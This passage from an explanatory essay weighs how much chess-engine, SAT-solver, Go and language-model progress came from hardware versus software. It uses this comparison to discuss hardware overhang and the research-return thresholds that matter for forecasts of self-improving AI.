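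It is wrong if the aim is to find out what the programmers of 1995 could have achieved with better ideas. They could have added late move reductions to an engine in an afternoon if someone had described the technique, but they could not have found the weights of a modern network even with a full description of the training method. Christiano wanted to exclude such material because including it could greatly overstate what human research achieves.

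Comparing Fritz with Stockfish 8 excludes the computing used for network training but still includes the computing used for test games. Fishtest, which runs those games, had been operating for over three years when Stockfish 8 came out in 2016. The 50-fold gain at the strength of the 1995 champion therefore includes an unknown contribution from modern computers.

The balance can lie even further toward development. One participant in Christiano's discussion gave the example of KataGo, a program for the board game Go. Running on a single processor core with almost no search, it held the rank of 5 dan on an online server. The participant said older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters. Nearly all the computing power behind KataGo's play there had gone into training.

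### One computer, several speeds

To calculate the hardware gain, one needs to know how much faster the new machine is than the old one. That depends on the program. jia.je ran the SPEC programs on an older Intel server processor, the Xeon E5-2680 v4, and with the same compiler settings on a desktop i9-12900KS and an ARM server processor, the Kunpeng 920:

| Program | Xeon | i9 | Kunpeng | i9 faster than Xeon by | i9 faster than Kunpeng by |
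|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 412 s | 158 s | 604 s | 2.6 times | 3.8 times |
| Othello engine | 287 s | 128 s | 379 s | 2.2 times | 3.0 times |
| Database | 296 s | 121 s | 377 s | 2.4 times | 3.1 times |
| Network simulator | 212 s | 74 s | 313 s | 2.8 times | 4.2 times |

The compiler also affects an engine's speed, and even two board-game engines can respond differently to the same change. On the same i9, Stockfish took 151 seconds with GCC in jia.je's *SPEC INT 2026 Intel i9 12900KS O3 GCC 16* and 206 seconds with LLVM in jia.je's *SPEC INT 2026 Intel i9 12900KS O3 LLVM 21*. The Othello engine was slightly faster with LLVM.

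The official results, which compare every machine with one reference computer, differ more. SPEC (2026) lists a server with Intel Xeon 6787P processors as 1,470 times as fast as the reference when running many copies of Stockfish, but only 658 times as fast when running copies of the Othello engine. The difference is 1.2 doublings, or about 80 rating points at 70 points per doubling. Someone who measured the hardware with the Othello engine would underestimate its contribution by that amount and probably credit those points to better chess software. SPEC (2026) also lists a later Stockfish result of 1,790, which is 22 percent higher, for another server with the same processor model and newer system software.

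hippke avoided most of this problem for 2013 and 2021 by timing Stockfish itself on both PCs. The problem is worse for hippke's first study, which relied on instructions per second. Li and colleagues found that the number of instructions for the same task varied by up to a factor of two among nine recent machines. Over 25 years the variation could easily be larger.

### Should progress fit into 64 kilobytes?

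Thorsten Czub had challenged programmers to beat Ed Schröder's early-1990s chess computer. In October 2025, in *The future of computer chess*, he used the same machine to define algorithmic progress. He argued that an algorithmic advance should fit into its 64 kilobytes of program memory and 8 kilobytes of working memory, and that one that didn't might really be hardware progress. He also reported that Martin Bryant, who wrote the engine Colossus Chess, considered hardware and software progress connected because new hardware makes new software possible.

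A poster called syzygy answered that the programmers of the 1980s had much better hardware than Alan Turing in 1948, so by the same rule there would have been no software progress since 1948. As evidence of software progress, he cited Zhukov's match, in which Stockfish easily beat Fruit 2.1, an engine from 2005, with a thousandth of Fruit's thinking time.

Christopher Whittington, another chess programmer, thought the 6502 was a poor basis for comparison. He proposed running Stockfish on an ordinary PC with only 64 kilobytes for its tables. He expected Stockfish to beat the engines from before 2005 even with that limit, but he believed that larger memories and much higher speeds had made most of the progress possible. For instance, an engine with a fast search can discover facts about a position that older programs had to calculate in advance.

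The measurements above allow a rough check on the memory part of his argument. Cutting Stockfish 15.1's table to 1 MB weakened it by 48 to 95 points, including 18 to 28 from the last halving. Four more halvings would bring the table to 64 KB. If each lowered the engine's strength by about as much as the last, the total loss would be 120 to 210 points. That is a real handicap, but far too small to explain a win at odds of 1,000 to 1.

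Hardware speed doesn't explain the result either. Stockfish had about 0.17 seconds per move on a modern PC. By syzygy's estimate, a single core became less than ten times faster between 2005 and 2020, so a 2005 PC would have needed less than two seconds for the same search. Computers of Fruit's generation could therefore have supplied everything Stockfish used during the game. But developers in 2005 lacked the means to create Stockfish, as syzygy conceded when he said that hardware had enabled the progress through the internet and the ability to run many fast games.

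Czub's rule measures how far newer ideas would improve a very small computer. It rules out a useful transposition table, because 8 kilobytes would hold only about 800 nodes at 10 bytes each. The Fruit match measures how much programs improved on computers that both generations could have used. It is the better standard for most of the history of chess engines, but it doesn't show how much an early-1990s chess computer could have improved.

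### What better experiments could separate

The effects of hardware and software are hard to separate, in large part because the necessary tests are missing. In the discussion of his prize, Christiano asked for the speed of an old and a new engine on both old and new machines, and for a curve of each engine's strength against nodes per move with the old and the new amount of memory. These measurements would show how much each engine loses on old machines from the processor's instructions, the smaller memory and the shorter search. Running the engines on real old machines would avoid guesses about which instructions those machines lack, and counting pairs of games would reduce the distortion from draws.

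The effect of development compute could also be tested, although with much more effort. Programmers could retrain a small NNUE network on only as many positions as a 1995 team could have produced, and retune the search using only as many games as that team could have played. The resulting loss of strength would measure the contribution of later computers, provided the programmers did not reuse settings they already knew to be good.

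Other disagreements would remain after all these tests. If a bitboard engine gains 30 points from a 64-bit processor and an older engine gains nothing, nobody can tell from matches whether to credit the chip or the bitboards. The same goes for a compiler that speeds up both engines by different amounts. Whittington asked whether an 11-piece tablebase would be hardware or software progress if programmers could build it only because they had more memory than for the 10-piece one. If the program was unchanged, someone studying how engines are developed would call it hardware progress, because the extra memory made the table possible, while a player who downloads the finished table to an unchanged PC would call it software progress.

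## What chess suggests about algorithmic progress in AI

People who forecast AI study chess engines because few other kinds of software have such a long record on such a consistent measure. Many of them want to know how quickly AI would improve if research effort grew enormously, for instance because AI systems took over the research. Grace collected her data on chess and five other fields to help answer this question. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably double in quality every six months to five years, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems keep improving themselves, might take about as long. She added that past rates are only a rough guide, because future research could have far more researchers and money.

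Christiano had a similar aim when he offered his prize in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to know how much AI would gain from a massive increase in research. Adaptation mattered to him because, if AI systems multiplied the research but not the supply of chips, improvements that help only on bigger computers would add little.

### Hardware overhang

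A hardware overhang could make progress sudden, because anyone who finds better software can run it immediately on existing machines. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke inferred from chess, where the overhang was two to three orders of magnitude, that future algorithms will probably improve the use of today's hardware by a similar factor.

hippke also had another kind of overhang in mind, which arises because training a neural network takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose a company needs 10,000 chips to train a system and ten chips to run one copy. When training ends, the same chips can run 1,000 copies. The chess experiment does not measure this kind, since it only compares finished programs.

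The inference from chess to AI is weak. It assumes that programmers will improve software as much in the coming decades as they did in the past two, and that other problems leave as much room for improvement as chess did. hippke called for tests on other problems, such as voice and image recognition, and suspected that improving software for very slow machines would soon yield diminishing returns. New software may also need hardware that older computers lack, such as graphics cards with a lot of memory. If so, existing machines would be of little use for running it, and the overhang would be smaller.

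### Old and new SAT solvers on old and new machines

A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true. For "(A or B) and (not A or C)", setting A and C to true works. Real formulas can have many thousands of variables, and engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking circuit designs.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran all four combinations of program and machine, which Hyatt had wanted to do for chess. Their three old solvers date from 1996 to 2003 and their three new ones from 2016 to 2019. The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a 2019 machine with Xeon processors. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The three solvers in each group solved, on average:

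| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer | Hardware effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 | 27 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 | 97 |
| Software effect | 41 | 111 | |

The new solvers solved 94 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers solved 80 on the new one. From this close result, Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. But the comparison leaves out the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. Between those two combinations, the number of problems solved rose by 138, and 70 of these required both a new solver and a new computer. Hardware's share of the progress is therefore 20 percent if it is counted first and 70 percent if it is counted last, with an average of 45 percent.

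The experiment also gives unusually clear evidence that software is adapted to the hardware of its time. MapleSat, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most problems on the new computer, 195, while MiniSat, from 2008, solved 178. On the old computer, MiniSat solved 84 and MapleSat solved 77. Fichte and colleagues suspected that strong tuning for modern hardware was part of the reason. Memory size was not a factor, because every solver had 512 megabytes on both machines.

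These shares depend heavily on the choice of solvers. On hardware twenty years newer, the old solver Grasp solved only three more problems, while another, siege, solved 56 more. If a problem counts as solved when any solver in the group solves it, the two sides tie at 124 problems each, and hardware's average share is 50 percent.

The results also depend on the choice of problems. Fichte and colleagues rejected one set from the early 1990s because a modern solver finished almost every problem in under a second, and they rejected many recent problems as too large for the old computer. Their set draws on competitions from 2009 and 2012, several years after the old solvers appeared, which probably favors the new solvers. The new solvers also came close to solving all 200 problems on the new computer, so a harder set might have shown a larger interaction.

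### About half for Go

Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap, one extra piece on the board for the weaker player at the start. When programs played copies of themselves with more computing power, a doubling added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, and the gains shrank as computing power grew.

Grace considered these figures consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the progress. Hardware's share is half if, for example, a stone is worth 100 points and computers double in speed every two years, because hardware then supplies 50 of the 100 points gained each year. If a stone is worth 150 points, hardware's share falls to a third. Her estimate is therefore as rough here as it was for chess.

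Her data also stop in 2013, before neural networks transformed computer Go. KataGo's strong play on one processor core, with almost no search, shows that the earlier trend was a poor guide to what came next. Progress was uneven even before neural networks. In an annual challenge against strong young players, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change over another three years.

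### Training costs and the size of the model

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in neural networks by how much less computing power it takes to train a network to a given level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reported that matching AlexNet, the leading image-recognition network of 2012, took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown warned in the paper that this figure could greatly underestimate progress, because it leaves out the work that first made such performance possible. Compared with methods from before AlexNet, the gain might be astronomical. The same measurement problem arises in chess when an old engine cannot reach modern strength at any practical speed.

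Estimates for language models are larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted equations to data on hundreds of past models. Gundlach and colleagues report its estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The computing power used for training grew by seven orders of magnitude over about the same period, so software's share of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude, would be 38 percent.

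Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind the factor of 22,000. They trained small models, changed one component at a time and measured how much computing power each change saved. The separate savings multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. The techniques overlapped, much as Stockfish's pruning rules do. Even with published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total stayed below 100.

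Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the models. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, had a growing advantage over LSTMs, the older design for text, as the computing power increased. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, the results were:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between the size of the model and the amount of data | 3.7 times |
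| All other changes | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the figure of 3,360 depends on extending the curves across several orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two designs' slopes by 25 percent, the first two rows still accounted for most of the gain. But they may not have found the best settings for LSTMs at every size, and better settings could narrow the gap.

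*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by contrast, tested whether newer methods gain more from extra computing power and found a negligible effect. Such an effect is hard to find in historical data because newer methods and greater computing power arrived together, as better programs and faster computers did in chess. Experiments that vary the method and the computing power separately are better evidence that the effect exists, though its size at the frontier remains uncertain.

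If Gundlach and colleagues are right, better algorithms have helped language models more at larger computing budgets. At a small budget of 10^16 arithmetic operations, they estimate that algorithms may have cut the computation needed by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 from ten years of Moore's law. At the largest budgets, the estimated factor is in the thousands. Chess software likewise contributed less than hardware at the strength of the 1995 champion and more than hardware at modern strength.

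Comparing the yearly rates also requires similar conditions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the recent estimates for language models. The chess rates below come from the matches between old and new engines:

| Task | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Playing chess at the strength of the 1995 champion, 1995–2016 | 1.2 times |
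| Playing chess at the strength of recent engines, from 2005 or 2013 to 2020 or 2021 | 1.5 to 1.6 times or more |
| Training small language models | 1.5 times |
| Initial training of the largest language models | 2.1 to 3 times |
| The whole process of making a language model, including later training | 3.5 to 10 times |

Language models have improved faster than chess engines on both small and large computers, but the difference is modest on small ones. The tenfold rate comes from a February 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. That estimate covers more of the development process than the lower figures do, so the table does not show that progress has sped up.

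### Progress without new ideas

A gain that depends on scale can keep growing after the research has stopped. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a transformer with a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, always takes half as much computation to train as an ordinary transformer. Its efficiency relative to ordinary transformers therefore stays the same from year to year, but its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year because developers train larger models. A forecaster who mistook that 63 percent for the pace of invention would expect it to continue even if budgets stopped growing.

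Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what could happen then. With algorithmic quality A and training compute T,

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until T also grows. AI systems that only improved algorithms would soon stop making progress.

They also offer a more optimistic reading. Researchers may have found methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that suit a fixed budget instead. The cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2, from 2019, has fallen 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. This suggests that people can keep making gains on a fixed target when they work on it, although GPT-2 is larger than the models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

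Chess cannot settle the question, because almost nobody still works on engines for slow computers.

### Where the parallel with chess breaks down

The chess experiments vary the computing power a finished program uses for each move. The estimates for language models count the computing power used to train the model, which in chess is part of development. These two uses of computing power can substitute for each other. According to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. But these models need more computing power to run. Counting only training compute would therefore show a large gain in efficiency, even though part of the computation has moved from training to use.

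"Hardware progress" also means something different in AI than in chess. Comparisons of chess engines on ordinary PCs hold the price of the machine roughly constant. The training compute of notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold a year, while Moore's law, at 32-fold per decade, accounts for about 1.4-fold a year. Most of the remaining growth must have come from more chips, more specialized chips and longer training. Investors can stop paying for these even if chips continue to improve.

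Chess is also a single task, while developers expect a language model to write programs, answer medical questions and summarize contracts. Progress can be fast on some of these tasks and slow on others, in which case no single efficiency factor could describe it. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems will speed up work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, without becoming much more useful elsewhere.

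Finally, AI has no equivalent of the Elo scale. Researchers move on to harder tests as models master the old ones, and a model's skill at predicting text depends on the text used to test it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tries to solve this by putting models that took different tests on a common scale. It is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho and four co-authors published in 2025. In Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a rise of about 15 points on the index. Forecasters can use the index for AI as they have long used Elo for chess, but what a point means still depends on which tests are included.

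### What extra research effort brings

To forecast the effect of more research, one needs to know how much progress each increase in effort has produced. The equation that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho fitted to Stockfish's record in *Estimating Idea Production* is

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research. If efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

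The value r = 1 is a threshold for self-improving AI. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that research effort, I, is proportional to their efficiency, A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. The estimate for Stockfish, 0.825, is below the threshold.

That result assumes that 99 rating points equal one doubling of efficiency. With a smaller value, the same rating gains represent more doublings, and r rises in proportion:

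r = 0.825 × 99 / (points per doubling)

The value of r is 1 at 82 points per doubling and almost 1.4 at 60. Measured values for Stockfish range from 12 to about 150 points per doubling, depending on the openings and the time limit, so the chess record is not enough to determine which side of the threshold r is on. Self-play inflation could also make the estimate of r too high, although part of the error would cancel out if the 99 points were inflated too.

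How effort is measured matters just as much. Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 54 percent a year between versions 3 and 13. If, to use invented figures, the number of tests had grown by 69 percent a year and the number of programmers by 20 percent, r would be about 0.83 with tests as the measure of effort and 2.4 with programmers. *Estimating Idea Production* describes the same difficulty in deciding whether to count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs.

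Because Fishtest's tests use so much computing power, the 0.825 describes what happened when ideas and computing power grew together. AI systems might multiply the ideas while computing power stayed the same, and most of those ideas would have to wait for testing. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same problem for AI companies, citing an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Researchers have tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but the results have been inconclusive.

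Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research for language models at about 1, because efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They then calculate that AI progress would start to sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Capabilities Index made research at least 15 percent more productive. The actual figure has been about 9 percent, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using AI, spread over 16 index points. Other returns to research change the threshold:

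| Return to research | Basis | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Stockfish, at 99 points per doubling | 19% |
| 1.0 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.4 | Stockfish, at 60 points per doubling | 11% |
| 2.1 | Language models, if efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort threefold | 7% |

None of the chess values would change their conclusion that the process is not yet self-sustaining. The tenfold estimate would change it, but only if research effort has continued to grow no more than threefold a year, which is doubtful. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. With a twofold gain, the 9 percent falls to about 4 percent, below every threshold in the table.

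All the thresholds could be too low. They rely on a line fitted to index scores and training compute across models, and its slope may include some of the effect of better algorithms, as with the 31 chess programs. If the true slope were half as steep, every threshold would double. On the other hand, Cunningham and colleagues expect the productivity gain per point to keep rising as AI systems become more useful in research.

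Research by AI agents may also have different returns from research by humans. In a test described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Humans kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain. This is only one task and one run, but it is a reason not to assume that returns measured on human programmers will apply to AI agents.

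### Is chess a biased choice?

One participant in the discussion of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* objected that chess gives forecasters little evidence about AI. The participant argued that problems solved quickly don't leave long records, so choosing a problem with a long record means choosing slow progress. Requiring a consistent measure also favors fields without breakthroughs. In some fields nearly all the progress came from hardware, while in others a single paper cut the computing power needed by 20 orders of magnitude. Forecasters would need a reason to think that AI resembles chess in this respect.

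Christiano replied that this is a reason to study several fields, including SAT solving and factoring large numbers, and that someone who does so will predict better than someone who studies none. He also thought machine learning, like chess, had advanced through many small tricks. He doubted huge breakthroughs were common in problems people already cared about, and asked for examples.

The objection is partly right about speed. Chess software has improved more slowly than language models, and more slowly than image recognition, whose 44-fold gain is equivalent to 1.7-fold a year. But selection can also make progress look faster than is typical. Grace points out that people tend to report on fields that have improved quickly, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than others because developers aim for them. Even within one field, different choices of examples can suggest very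 different rates. In SAT competitions, performance rose by only 5 to 15 percent a year, while surveys of problems that researchers chose afterwards showed much faster progress. One such problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. Another remained unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every year from 1994 to 2001.

The evidence since the discussion favors the objector on breakthroughs. Measured in orders of magnitude, the switch to transformers supplies 72 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Their total is smaller than the earlier 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, but even if many small tricks made up that entire difference, the switch would still account for 59 percent of the gain. In Stockfish, by comparison, neural networks added about 90 of the 631 points gained between versions 3 and 13 in self-tests. People already cared about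 SAT solving when it had its own breakthrough in the late 1990s, as solvers began to learn from failed attempts.

Christiano's broader advice is sounder. In both SAT solving and language modeling, newer software gains more from bigger computers than older software does, so adaptation is not unique to chess. But rates of progress differ too much between fields for their average to forecast progress in AI.

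His plan also depends on comparing returns to research, which are hard to measure in any field. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn in *Estimating Idea Production* that in many practical cases, no available measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect.
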